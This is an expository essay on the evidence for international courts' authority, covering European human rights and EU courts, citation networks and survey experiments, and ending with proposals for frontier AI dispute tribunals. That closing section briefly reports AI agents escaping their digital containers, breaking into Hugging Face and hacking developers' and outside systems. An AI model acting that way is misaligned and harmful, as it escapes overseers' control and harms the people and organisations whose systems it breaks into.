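A compliance count covers only governments that have lost a case, so it misses those that change their laws because a neighbour lost. It also doesn't measure how much the rulings demanded, and judges may protect their record by asking little of governments that would resist. Researchers have examined both possibilities statistically, mainly in Europe, whose two largest courts decide enough cases to compare. The Strasbourg court issued 200 judgments between 1960 and 1990 and well over 20,000 in the next three decades, according to Madsen, Mayoral and colleagues (2022) in *Sovereignty, Substance, and Public Support for European Courts' Human Rights Rulings*.

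### Reform in countries that nobody sued

In 1981 the Strasbourg court held in *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* that Northern Ireland could not treat sex between consenting men as a crime. The judgment bound only the United Kingdom, which changed the law in Northern Ireland the next year. Ireland and Cyprus had similar offences left over from British rule, and both kept them until they had lost cases of their own. Cyprus did not reform its law until 1998.

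The reactions of two stubborn governments are weak evidence of how the others reacted. Helfer and Voeten (2014), in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change*, matched the court's rulings on lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) issues with the laws of every Council of Europe member state to find out whether a judgment against one country made reform more likely in the rest.

The court's effect is hard to isolate because European attitudes were changing anyway and the judges pay attention to such changes. When the court required Britain in 2002 to recognise the new gender of a transgender woman, Christine Goodwin, it relied on a continuing international trend towards recognition. If judges wait for a trend before they rule, reforms that were already coming will look like results of the ruling. Helfer and Voeten therefore also collected data on LGBT policies that the court's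 judgments had not affected, and used them to estimate how fast laws were changing without the court.

Suppose that 4% of the countries with a certain old law repeal it each year, and that this rises to 10% after the court rules against one of them. Over the same period, the yearly rate of reform on a comparable issue that the court has not ruled on rises from 4% to 6%. The general trend then accounts for two of the six extra percentage points, and the judgment accounts for four. After ten years, about 65% of the countries would have repealed the law, compared with 46% without the judgment.

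Helfer and Voeten found that a judgment against one country substantially increased the probability of reform across Europe. The effect was especially large where public acceptance of sexual minorities was low, provided that either national courts could use Strasbourg precedents to strike down laws or the government was not ideologically opposed to reform. Voeten's summary for general readers, The Monkey Cage's *The imperfect but real effects of international institutions on LGBT rights* (2013), describes the pattern more starkly. Where the public was accepting and the government urban and secular, reform happened without the court. Governments that depended on rural, religious or nationalist voters tended to resist whatever the court did. The court made a difference where the public disapproved but the government had no strong objection. Voeten concluded that a substantial number of countries,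 especially in Eastern and Southern Europe, had more liberal laws than they would have had without the court.

Ireland's delay fits these conditions. The Irish Supreme Court rejected David Norris's challenge to the country's offences in 1983, partly because the European Convention was not part of Irish law. Cyprus fits less well, because its courts could apply the Convention, but its Supreme Court declined to follow *Dudgeon* in 1982 and preferred the dissent of the Cypriot judge in Strasbourg.

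The main weakness of the comparison is that the court didn't choose its issues at random. In 2010 it declined to require same-sex marriage, when only six of the 47 member states allowed it. Issues without a favourable judgment may therefore be the ones on which reform was slower anyway, which would exaggerate the court's effect. The estimated effect was largest in less accepting countries, which is somewhat reassuring, because a court that merely followed public opinion should have had little effect there. But those countries also had more old laws left to repeal, and many of them wanted to join the European Union, which pressed candidates on discrimination. Statistical adjustment can only partly separate the court's influence from the European Union's, because both reached the same governments at about the same time.

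Still, this is better evidence of authority beyond the parties than a single example such as Ireland's reform of its prisoner-voting law, because it includes the countries that did nothing. It also suggests that counting only losing governments can miss much of a court's influence.

### What governments tell the judges in Luxembourg

A court could also improve its record by avoiding rulings that governments would defy. The European Court of Justice (ECJ) is a good place to study this because governments tell the judges in advance what they want. When a national court refers a question, any member state may file a brief, even if it has no part in the dispute. The three governments that opposed the resin importer in *Van Gend en Loos* filed briefs, and the court ruled against them.

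Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, used such briefs to test whether judges respond to political threats. One threat is that the losing government will ignore the ruling, which is safer when other governments agree with it and will not press it to comply. The other is legislative override, in which governments jointly change the law to undo a ruling. For each legal issue in rulings from 1987 to 1997, the researchers recorded which side won and which side the governments' briefs supported, giving more weight to governments with more votes in the Council, the EU body where ministers legislate. To allow for the legal merits, they also took account of the recommendation of the Advocate General, the court's independent adviser. They found that the governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on the rulings.

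Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalysed the same data in 2012 and rejected this conclusion. They argued that the threat of override was not credible. Governments can undo the court's reading of the EU treaties only by amending the treaties, and every member state must ratify the amendment. Changing ordinary legislation is easier, but it usually needs a proposal from the Commission and a large majority in the Council, and the governments are seldom that united. They also thought that disobedience gives the court more work instead of silencing it, because firms or the Commission sue a government that breaks EU law. In their analysis, Stone Sweet's theory that litigation leads to more litigation explained the rulings far better than the court's fear of governments did.

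Carrubba and colleagues defended their findings in the same journal issue. On their theory, overrides should be rare if the threat of override works, since judges will avoid rulings that would provoke one. That is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test by counting overrides, because they would be rare whether the threat always worked or nobody believed it.

The pension dispute of the 1990s is evidence for both sides, because governments saved their pension funds a great deal of money but did not stop the ECJ from extending its case law. In May 1990 the court held in *Barber* that company pensions count as pay, so men and women must receive them on equal terms. Pension funds feared huge bills for past decades. The governments attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited the ruling, with some exceptions, to pension rights earned after the date of the judgment, and in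 1993 the court adopted the same limit. But in 1994 it held that the protocol did not restrict the right to join a pension scheme, which mattered to the many women whom schemes had excluded for working part-time.

*Barber* was not the only override. In *Can member states override the Court of Justice of the EU?*, Larsson (2020) found overrides in many of the disputes he examined, but he defined an override broadly, as any change of law after a ruling that brings the law closer to what national politicians want. This includes changes to legislation that leave the court's reading of the treaties alone, and Stone Sweet and Brunell could accept such changes without giving up their main argument.

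### Fear of override or a good argument

Even if rulings tend to match the governments' briefs, threats may not be the reason. Suppose ten governments argue that a ruling for the plaintiff would bankrupt their health services, and the court rules against the plaintiff. The judges may have feared that the governments would change the law. They may instead have learned something about health services from the briefs, which are meant to inform the court. Or the earlier case law may already have favoured the governments, which filed briefs because they expected to win.

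The Advocate General's recommendation only partly helps to separate these explanations. An Advocate General reads the same briefs as the judges and could be persuaded by the same argument or worried by the same threat. Governments also choose the Advocates General, so their opinions are not a neutral measure of the law.

Larsson and Naurin (2016), in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, had a better way to tell whether judges side with governments out of fear or because they are persuaded. They studied questions that national courts referred between 1997 and 2008, and used the fact that some rulings are easier to override than others. A good argument should persuade judges equally whether governments need a qualified majority or unanimity to change the law, but the threat of an override should sway them more when a qualified majority is enough. The invented figures below show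 the share of cases the plaintiff wins before and after several more governments file briefs against the plaintiff.

| | Override needs a qualified majority | Override needs unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Judges fear override | 60% falls to 40% | 60% falls to 55% |
| Judges are persuaded | 60% falls to 45% | 60% falls to 45% |

Larsson and Naurin found that judges were more responsive to governments' positions when override was a more realistic prospect, as in the first row. They added that judges are uncertain how governments will react and sometimes misjudge the risk. The threat therefore affects rulings but gives governments only imprecise control over a court, since judges may defer when governments would not have acted or provoke a conflict they did not expect.

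This is the strongest evidence that fear plays some part, though it doesn't exclude persuasion. Changing the treaties usually requires unanimity, while changing ordinary legislation usually requires only a qualified majority. Judges have decades of their own case law on the treaties, so they may be harder to persuade on treaty questions. A cleaner test would follow a policy area that moved from unanimity to majority voting, as several did under the Lisbon Treaty in 2009, and check whether the judges paid more attention to governments afterwards while the legal text stayed the same.

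The briefs could also help show whether judges respond to legal argument or to politics. If a fifth government copies the arguments of the first four, the judges learn only that another government objects. Judges who respond to that brief are probably responding to politics. If judges respond to legal argument, a clever brief from Malta should persuade them as well as one from Germany, although Germany has far more votes. Records of the judges' discussions would be better evidence, but the ECJ deliberates in secret and does not publish dissents.

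All these studies count a ruling as a win for one side, which can hide judicial caution. A court may rule against a government but leave it much freedom in how to comply, or write a vague judgment that the government can accept.

### Fewer violations for Strasbourg's critics

The Strasbourg judges have less reason to fear being overridden than the ECJ's, since amending the Convention requires every member state to ratify. But they depend on governments for money, cooperation and new judges. Stiansen and Voeten (2020), in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, argue that the court would be hurt most by hostility from established democracies, whose support it needs to remain effective. Accommodating them would also harm its reputation less than accommodating an authoritarian government.

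They tested this with rulings up to 2019 and a record of what each government had asked for at the conferences that produced the Brighton Declaration and similar texts. They measured how often the court found violations by its government critics before and after the criticism, and compared the change with that for similar governments that had not criticised it. The court issued fewer judgments against established democracies that had criticised it. They also found some evidence that governments had recently appointed judges who were more deferential to states.

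The comparison controls for anything that affected all the governments alike, such as tougher rules on which complaints the court accepts, but not for changes within the countries that criticised the court. If British judges became better at applying the Convention in those years, the Strasbourg court would have had less to correct in British cases even if its own standards stayed the same. The finding on appointments also means that caution can have two sources. Sitting judges may find fewer violations as a strategy to calm a critic, or the critic may help to replace them with judges who find fewer violations because they sincerely favour governments.

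Later work with data up to 2023 partly supports Stiansen and Voeten. *International Courts and the Use of Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash* examines rulings on torture and inhuman treatment since 1967. It proposes that the court holds back on the subjects governments care most about and rules as usual on others. The subject matters because the ban on torture is absolute, so the judges can't openly give governments leeway in applying it the way they do with privacy or free speech. An article published by Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs likewise argues that the court retreated from progressive rulings on refugees and asylum seekers after the conferences.

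The court almost never announces that it is abandoning a precedent in a government's favour. To detect such changes, Helfer and Voeten (2022), in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?*, read every minority opinion attached to a Grand Chamber judgment between 1998 and 2018 and identified those in which judges accused the majority of quietly cutting back earlier protection. These accusations became significantly more common in the second decade.

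Dissenting judges are well placed to notice a retreat from precedent, since they know the case law and heard the deliberations. But having lost the argument, they also have a motive to accuse the majority of one, and other scholars reject the claim that the court has been covertly rolling back rights. The increase in such complaints is most useful as support for the figures on violations, because the two kinds of evidence have different flaws.

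None of this shows that caution wins compliance. Stiansen and Voeten measured how the court treated its critics, but not whether those governments then became more cooperative. Verfassungsblog's *The ECtHR's Coping Strategy* (2022) warns of the pitfalls of using deference to avoid backlash, at a time when some governments were delaying judgments and cutting back rights for unpopular groups. The criticism also continued. Denmark, which had hosted one of the reform conferences in 2018, was a leading author of the 2025 letter on migration. Perhaps the letter would have been harsher if the court had been bolder, but governments may also have learned that complaining makes the court more deferential.

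To find out, researchers would have to compare how fully the critics carried out judgments before and after the court became more lenient towards them. Even then, compliance might rise only because the court required less, which is another form of the selection problem with compliance counts.

### What a citation network measures

Judges, scholars and practising lawyers are another audience whose response is hard to count. They rarely have to carry out a judgment, but they leave a record of what they cite. Researchers turn these citations into a network, where each judgment is a point and each citation is an arrow from the later judgment to the earlier one.

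The simplest measure of a judgment's importance is the number of judgments that cite it. A common refinement gives every judgment two scores. Its authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the judgments that cite it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the judgments it cites. Because each score depends on the other, a computer starts with equal values, then recalculates them in turn and rescales them until they settle. A precedent ranks highly if the judgments that cite it also cite other leading precedents. The authority score measures a judgment's position in the citation network, not whether anybody obeyed it.

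Citation rankings can differ from lawyers' own. In 2014 the Swedish legal scholars Mattias Derlén and Johan Lindholm published a network study of the ECJ called *Goodbye van Gend en Loos, Hello Bosman?* In their network, *Van Gend en Loos*, the founding judgment on import duties, was less central than its fame suggests, while *Bosman*, a 1995 case about football transfers, was more central than its fame suggests. *Van Gend en Loos* has probably kept its force. Judges have less need to cite the case that created a doctrine when every lawyer accepts it, so a citation count can understate the importance of the most settled law.

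Judges may also cite more precedent because they expect resistance. In 2012, Yonatan Lupu and Voeten mapped the Strasbourg court's citations of its own case law. They found that the court chose precedents by legal issue rather than by country, and took more care to tie a judgment to earlier ones when it had most to gain from persuading national judges. *Minoritarian Activism*, Larsson's doctoral thesis on the ECJ, argues that judges there similarly cite precedent to convince resistant governments. A judgment may therefore have thirty citations because the judges were worried about how it would be received. How it was actually received has to be measured separately.

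References by other people are better evidence of a court's standing with the legal community, and so is what they will spend to obtain a precedent. In a 2014 study of the World Trade Organization, Krzysztof Pelc used citation networks to estimate how valuable each ruling was as a precedent. He argued that governments sometimes sue over trade worth little because they want a ruling they can use in a bigger case later. The rulings formally bind only the parties, so this spending suggests that governments expected later panels and other governments to take the rulings seriously.

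But even a national supreme court may cite a ruling while refusing to follow it. When the Cypriot judges declined to follow *Dudgeon* in 1982, they discussed the judgment and adopted its dissent, yet most citation networks would record this as one more citation of *Dudgeon*. Researchers can fix that by reading each citation and coding whether the judge followed, distinguished or rejected the precedent. A favourable citation would still meet only half of Alter and colleagues' test, because a court can recognise a ruling without doing anything to carry it out.

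## Survey experiments on what publics accept

Citations can show how judges and lawyers treat a court, but they show little about what the public thinks. Politicians who attack international courts often claim to speak for voters. In 2011 Kenneth Clarke, then Britain's justice secretary, warned that the public might turn against the European Convention on Human Rights if the Strasbourg court was too ready to replace national decisions with its own. He assumed that people care who makes a decision. Researchers have used survey experiments to test this and similar assumptions. They give randomly chosen groups slightly different accounts of a ruling and compare the answers.

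### How a vignette separates two causes

A person has to lose in the national courts before complaining to the Strasbourg court. So when that court finds a violation, it both disagrees with a national court and gives the applicant a win. Voters who are angry about a judgment that lets a foreign criminal stay may resent the foreign judges, or they may just have wanted the man deported. Researchers can't separate these explanations by studying real judgments, because the disagreement and the applicant's win always happen together.

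Madsen and colleagues wrote a vignette, a short invented case, in which the authorities in the respondent's own country decide to deport a foreigner convicted of a crime. He appeals to a national court, and the question then goes to "a European court". The researchers randomly varied whether the European court agreed with the national court and whether the foreigner could stay. Some versions could not happen in Strasbourg, such as one where the national court sides with the foreigner and the European court sides with the government, but without them the researchers could not separate the effect of the courts' agreement from the effect of the outcome.

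The invented figures below are the share of people who want the final decision carried out.

| | Foreigner can stay | Foreigner must leave |
|---|---|---|
| European court agrees with national court | 74% | 84% |
| European court disagrees with national court | 72% | 82% |

Disagreement between the courts lowers support by 2 points in each column, and letting the foreigner stay lowers it by 10 in each row. Strasbourg's real cases are all in the bottom left cell, where the foreigner lost at home and won in Europe, or the top right, where he lost twice. Support differs by 12 points between those two cells, and a commentator who saw only real cases might blame the whole gap on foreign interference, although it accounts for only 2 points.

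Because each person reads a randomly chosen version, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. A difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

### Results matter more than who overrules whom

Madsen and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in each of Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom in early 2020. Half of each sample read the deportation case. Most of the rest read about a person fined for burning a Quran (in Denmark and the United Kingdom) or a homeowner fighting eviction over a loan he considered unfair (in France and Spain). A translation error ruined a fourth case, written for Poland. Respondents then said whether they agreed with the decision, whether it should be implemented, and whether their country should continue to accept the authority of European courts.

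| Change when the applicant wins, in percentage points | Deportation | Quran burning | Eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the decision | −46 | −22 | +24 |
| Want it implemented | −8.5 | −4.2 | +5.5 |
| Accept European courts' authority | −10.4 | −5.3 | +6.1 |

Disagreement between the courts mattered much less. It lowered support for implementing the decision by less than 4 points in the deportation case and somewhat more in the Quran case. It had no detectable effect in the eviction case. It did not change people's acceptance of European courts' authority in any of the three cases.

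Denmark and the United Kingdom were partial exceptions. Averaged over the two cases in each country, disagreement lowered support for implementation by 5 points among Danes and 3.8 among Britons. Both publics were more satisfied with the rule of law at home than the other three, so they might have had more reason to resent interference. But within each country, people who were satisfied with their own legal system did not react more strongly than those who were dissatisfied. The Quran case also ran only in these two countries, so it is hard to separate the effect of the country from the effect of the case.

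Nationalists also responded to results. In the United Kingdom, 38% of people who identified only as British accepted the authority of European courts, compared with 72% of everyone else. Yet across the five countries, people with an exclusively national identity did not mind more than others when a European court overruled a national one. They minded more when the foreigner avoided deportation, including in a version of the story with no European court. They were also 9 points more likely than others to want the decision implemented when the person who burned the Quran won.

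Madsen and colleagues conclude that opposition to European courts is mostly about what the courts decide. If so, the Strasbourg court's recent caution towards its critics may not win over the public. Leaving more decisions to national judges addresses complaints about who decides, but voters who are angry about blocked deportations want more people deported. A human rights court can't promise that without abandoning the unpopular people it exists to protect.

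Many people wanted a decision carried out even though they disagreed with it, so the results are less gloomy for courts than they might seem. In the deportation case, 65% agreed with the decision they read about and 79% wanted it implemented. Given the 8.5-point effect, this implies that roughly three-quarters wanted the decision implemented even when it let the foreigner stay.

All three cases concerned individual rights, and the researchers chose them partly because they involve conflicts over values. Madsen and colleagues caution that people might object more to foreign judges in matters of national security or economic regulation. AI disputes could involve both, but none of the experiments described here covered a tribunal for such disputes.

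### What fair procedure can still explain

The psychologist Tom Tyler and others argue that people will accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair, meaning impartial, transparent and honest. The political scientists Gregory Caldeira and James Gibson doubt that this applies to international courts, because they think most people know too little about how these courts work to trust them enough to accept a ruling they oppose.

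The five-country experiment supports Caldeira and Gibson on one point, that people care little whether a national or a European court has the final say. It doesn't refute Tyler, because Madsen and colleagues did not vary whether the judges were impartial or honest.

Li and Han (2024) came closer to testing impartiality. They told Americans about an International Court of Justice (ICJ) case in which one judge cast a tie-breaking vote against the United States, and they varied that judge's nationality. They ran the experiment under President Trump and again under President Biden. Americans considered the court markedly less legitimate when the judge was Chinese. Judges from other countries, including Russia, had no comparable effect. The United States lost in every version, so the outcome of the case can't explain the difference. But respondents were reacting to a rival's nationality, and nothing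 they read suggested that the Chinese judge had behaved unfairly.

In Germany, it also mattered which court announced a ruling. *Do Preliminary References Increase Public Support for European Law?* (Cheruvu and Krehbiel, 2024) describes a September 2021 experiment that asked 1,205 Germans to imagine that their government had restricted entry for unvaccinated citizens of other European Union countries. One group read that the European Court of Justice (ECJ) had ruled the policy unlawful. The other read that Germany's Constitutional Court had asked the ECJ for its opinion and, based on that opinion, ruled the policy unlawful. In both versions, the government had to admit the travellers.

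People supported the decision more when it came from the German Constitutional Court, by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Support rose from 0.39 to 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1, among people who trusted the Constitutional Court more than the ECJ. The German court's involvement had no detectable effect on everyone else's support.

This is evidence for an old argument about preliminary references, that a government finds it harder to defy a European ruling once its own judges have adopted it. It is also close to a best case, because the Constitutional Court is unusually popular and rarely refers questions to the ECJ. A second experiment, about taxes and with less prominent German courts, gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible. But a national court can't increase support for a European ruling if it lacks public support itself.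 In a 2018 survey, people trusted their national legal system more than the ECJ in only 14 of the 28 countries then in the EU.

The two experiments are compatible because they varied different things, although Cheruvu and Krehbiel present their finding as a challenge to the view that process doesn't matter. Madsen and colleagues found that it made very little difference when a European court ruled against a national one, except for a small effect in Denmark and the United Kingdom. Cheruvu and Krehbiel tested what happens when a trusted national court endorses the European ruling, and found that this reassured people who distrusted the ECJ. Neither experiment suggests that a good procedure would make up for a result as unpopular as the one in the deportation case.

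### Arguments in a court's defence

The International Criminal Court (ICC) may act only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to investigate properly, a rule called complementarity. Its officials use the rule to answer the charge that they violate national sovereignty. By 2019 about 30% of the prosecutor's public statements and press releases mentioned it.

*Complementarity and Public Views on Overlapping Domestic and International Courts* (Zvobgo and Chaudoin, 2022) tested whether the argument works. It surveyed 10,402 people in Georgia, Israel, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States between 2019 and 2021. Some randomly chosen respondents read an explanation of complementarity modelled on the prosecutor's language. All respondents then said whether they supported an ICC investigation that could reach their own side or, in South Africa, other African countries. The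 survey also asked whether they supported a national investigation, because the threat of foreign prosecutors might make one more attractive.

| | Support for ICC investigation without the argument | Change with it, in points | Support for national investigation without the argument | Change with it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 25% | +7 | 54% | +6 |
| Georgia | 54% | +1.5 | 45% | −2 |
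| Philippines | 79% | +1.5 | 84% | −3 |
| United States | 73% | −4 | 80% | less than +1 |
| South Africa | 91% | −2.5 | 65% | +5 |

Only the two increases in Israel and South Africa's increase for a national investigation were clearly more than chance. Where support was already high, it may have had little room to rise, so Zvobgo and Chaudoin tested this explanation in the United States. They told some Americans that the ICC was accused of bias against their country, which lowered support to about 66%. Adding a message about the court's promotion of human rights raised support to 72%, which shows there was room for an increase, but adding the complementarity argument instead left it at about 66%.

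A likely reason is that complementarity promises people that a foreign court will respect their justice system, but also implies that the court is acting because that system failed. Zvobgo and Chaudoin suspect that this sounds colonial in countries such as South Africa and the Philippines. They did not test this, and it doesn't explain why Israelis were the ones who responded, even though most of them thought the ICC was biased against them.

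*Defending the European Court of Human Rights* (Dinas and Gonzalez-Ocantos, 2021) tested how people in Britain responded to several arguments against curbing or leaving the court. Support for the court rose when people were told that it reliably did the job governments had given it. Telling them that Britain was one of the governments in charge had less effect. Support also rose when people learned that Denmark backed the court and Russia opposed it, and rose further when they were told how much the British trust Danes and distrust Russians. Praising the court's mission to promote democracy and peace had no detectable effect.

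That last result seems to conflict with the American one, in which a message about human rights did help. However, the American message was a response to an accusation of bias, and it concerned a different court. The British and American results are more consistent on how friendly and rival countries affect opinion. Britons liked the court in their experiment better when Denmark supported it, and Americans thought less of the ICJ when a Chinese judge cast the deciding vote.

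### A judgment that arrived during a survey

People in a vignette experiment know the case is imaginary, but the ECJ's judgment on Oriol Junqueras allowed researchers to measure how the public reacted to a real one.

Junqueras was vice-president of the Catalan government that held an independence referendum in 2017, although Spain's Constitutional Court had forbidden it. In May 2019, while on trial, he was elected to the European Parliament. Spain's Supreme Court asked the ECJ whether his election gave him immunity, and in October sentenced him to thirteen years in prison for sedition and misuse of public funds. On 19 December the ECJ ruled that he had enjoyed immunity from the moment the election results were announced. The leader of Vox, a radical right-wing party, called the ruling a new humiliation for Spain, and "Spexit" became the country's top trending topic on Twitter.

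The European Social Survey, a large academic poll, was conducting interviews in Spain from 8 November to 27 January. *Can EU Judicial Intervention Increase Polity Scepticism?* (Turnbull-Dugarte and Devine, 2020) compares the 1,187 people interviewed before the judgment with the 481 interviewed afterwards. The interviews were not scheduled around the judgment, so their timing worked somewhat like random assignment. The two groups were similar in age, gender, income, education and political leaning.

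Respondents said, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether European unification should go further (0) or had already gone too far (10). The later group scored 0.48 points higher, an increase of 13%. The share of people on the sceptical side of the scale rose from about 17% to 23%. Dissatisfaction with Spanish democracy also rose, by 0.32 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

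A timing design is weaker than random assignment because people interviewed late may be harder to reach and other things happen in the meantime. In January 2020, for instance, Spain got a new government after Junqueras's party abstained in the vote. Turnbull-Dugarte and Devine checked for a more general shift and found no change in Spaniards' trust in the United Nations, views on immigration or satisfaction with the national government. Opinion of the EU did not change in Croatia or Latvia, where the same survey was under way. Distrust of the legal system did rise in Spain, as one would expect if the judgment was the cause. These checks make it likely that the judgment reduced support for the EU, at least for some weeks.

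It is less clear why support fell. Turnbull-Dugarte and Devine think the judgment reminded Spaniards how much sovereignty they had given up, and the 2021 journal version of their study limits this theory to rulings that go against national policy or opinion. But the judgment both contradicted Spanish institutions and helped a separatist whom many Spaniards wanted in prison. As with a real Strasbourg case, the fall in support would look the same whether people objected to the foreign judges or to the winner.

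An earlier Spanish ruling suggests that a national court can also provoke this kind of reaction. In 2010, also during an opinion survey, Spain's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a law that gave Catalonia more autonomy. Casas, Curci and De Moragas (2024), in *Judicial Decisions, Backlash and Secessionism*, found that support for Catalan independence rose by 5 percentage points. The audiences and questions differed, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared. Still, people who disliked the national court's decision turned against the state behind it, much as Spaniards later turned against the EU.

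The Junqueras case also qualifies the German finding, because Spain's Supreme Court had referred the question to the ECJ and this did not protect the EU from the reaction. In the German vignette, the national court then ruled the same way as the ECJ, whereas in January 2020 the Spanish court decided that Junqueras, as a convicted prisoner, still could not take up his seat. A reference probably helps only if the national judges then support the ECJ's answer.

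### Whether a ruling makes defiance less popular

A government thinking of ignoring a judgment will want to know whether voters would mind. In *A WTO Ruling Matters*, Matsumura (2019) compared how people responded when a foreign country accused their government of breaking a trade agreement and when the World Trade Organization ruled that it had. People were less supportive of continuing to break the agreement after the ruling than after the accusation. This is evidence that a ruling affects public opinion more than a complaint alone does. But the effect depended on how well the country that won the case was itself complying, so people seem to have considered reciprocity as well as legality.

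It is harder to know how much defying a court hurts a government that doesn't face competitive elections. *Does shaming make non-compliance with international court rulings costlier?* (2025) examines whether public criticism from abroad reduces Chinese citizens' support for their government when it disobeys a court. Chinese opinion before the 2016 South China Sea award is a reason to be careful with general statements of support for courts. According to Asia Society's *Surveys Found Majority of Chinese Actually Supported South China Sea Arbitration*, much of the public favoured arbitration, but respondents in a 2013 survey were on average more than 91% certain that China's claims were correct. People who expect to win have little reason to oppose a court, and their answers don't show whether they would accept a loss.

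Publics in other countries also matter if those countries are to help punish a state that breaks the law. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, none of which is firmly aligned with the West or its rivals. Some respondents read that the ICC had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, and others read the same accusation from the United States. The American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to support sanctions. The ICC's accusation had small effects, mostly in the intended direction but often indistinguishable from chance. Its effects were strongest among people who trusted the ICC and had not already made up their minds.

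So a court may be a better messenger than a great power, but mainly because the great power is a very poor one. Accusing Russia also raised trust in the ICC as a source of information, but lowered trust in the United States when it was the accuser. The gain in trust could help a court build support over time, although people who doubted Russia's guilt tended to think worse of whoever accused it.

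### From a survey answer to pressure on a government

Everyone in a vignette experiment reads about the ruling, but many people outside the survey never hear of it, which is why Cheruvu and Krehbiel describe their own result as a best-case scenario. The Junqueras judgment made the front pages, where few international rulings appear and where an effect on opinion is most likely.

Respondents also give up nothing by answering. Someone who tells an interviewer that a decision should be implemented may not care enough to change their vote over it. Popular authority requires the public to act on rulings as well as accept them, and a survey can measure only acceptance.

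Governments don't need to please the average respondent. For *Do Citizens in Backsliding Democracies Support International Courts' Judicial Power?* (2025), Cheruvu and Krehbiel asked 2,000 Hungarians in March 2022, shortly before the country's election, whether the ECJ should have the final say on whether a Hungarian law violates democratic standards. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support was 0.74 among opposition supporters and 0.42 among supporters of Fidesz, the governing party. Opposition supporters with stronger democratic values supported the ECJ more, while Fidesz supporters mostly opposed its power regardless of their democratic values.

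This survey had no random assignment, so it can't establish that party loyalty causes the difference. The two camps also differed in ideology and confidence in the ECJ, and controlling for such factors halved the gap. But the cause may not matter much for predicting what the government would do. Most of the people who wanted the ECJ to restrain Fidesz were never going to vote for the party, so it could ignore the court without losing their votes.

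Defying a court with public support is riskier for a government when elections are close and voters expect it to obey courts. In a cross-country comparison, Krehbiel found that governments lose votes by defying national courts where the norm of compliance is strong. A member of the German parliament once told the political scientist Georg Vanberg that anyone who took on the Constitutional Court could easily get "a bloody nose". There is much less evidence that voters punish a government for defying an international court.

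Somebody usually has to turn a ruling into a political problem for the government. In the 1980s Britain denied married women a benefit for people who had given up work to care for a disabled relative. One of these women, Jacqueline Drake, won her case at the ECJ in 1986, and a British tribunal applied the ruling. According to Alter and Jeannette Vargas, whose account Cheruvu and Krehbiel retell, the Equal Opportunities Commission, a public body that promoted such cases, then held meetings and ran a large media campaign. The Conservative government, which presented itself as the defender of the family, found the benefit too embarrassing to withhold. The commission had made little progress with ministers through ordinary lobbying, and the judgment gave it something popular to campaign on.

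## What has been proposed for settling frontier AI disputes

Nobody has set up a tribunal for disputes over frontier AI, so there is no record to study. Only a few proposals exist, mostly by researchers, and most devote a page or less to who would decide a dispute. They also differ in the kinds of dispute they cover.

### Disputes between states and disputes with developers

Several proposals start from a treaty that limits how powerful AI models may become. One government might accuse another of allowing a forbidden training run or hiding a data centre. Governments might also disagree about when the limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers letting a council of experts decide when AI is safe enough to loosen the limits, but points out that governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts. A country might also leave the treaty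 when others deny its right to do so. The UN, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. Finke does not try to work out how to handle a contested withdrawal.

States could also quarrel over cross-border harm, with or without a treaty. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of his *Foreign Affairs* article on slowing the AI race, describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their digital containers in the spring of 2026. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, and stole private information. Other developers, including Anthropic, Google and China's Tencent, have found that their agents hacked the developers' own systems, outside businesses or governments. A government hacked by a foreign developer's agents could pursue the developer,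 its home state, or both.

A developer may also have a dispute with its own government. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

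A company has few ways to challenge such an order. American law exempts most export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge government agencies in court, though constitutional claims remain possible. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) does not hear cases brought by companies, and investment treaties do not protect a company against its own government. A tribunal would also have had to act quickly, because the models were available again after 19 days.

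### A council of governments as judge

The most detailed texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It argues that superintelligence, AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban superintelligence and create an international agency to enforce the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that MIRI's researchers revised the text in November 2025.

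Article XI, on disputes, is nearly the same in both versions. A government that suspects another of a violation notifies that government, the agency's director-general and its Executive Council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not resolve the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council and ask for an inspection. The Council can have the agency's technical staff gather documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution. If it finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or require the country to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

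The Executive Council is made up of governments, fifteen in the first version: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the other parties help to elect. If all fifteen were present, eight votes would be enough to find a violation. No government has a veto, and Article XI does not bar the accuser or the accused from voting.

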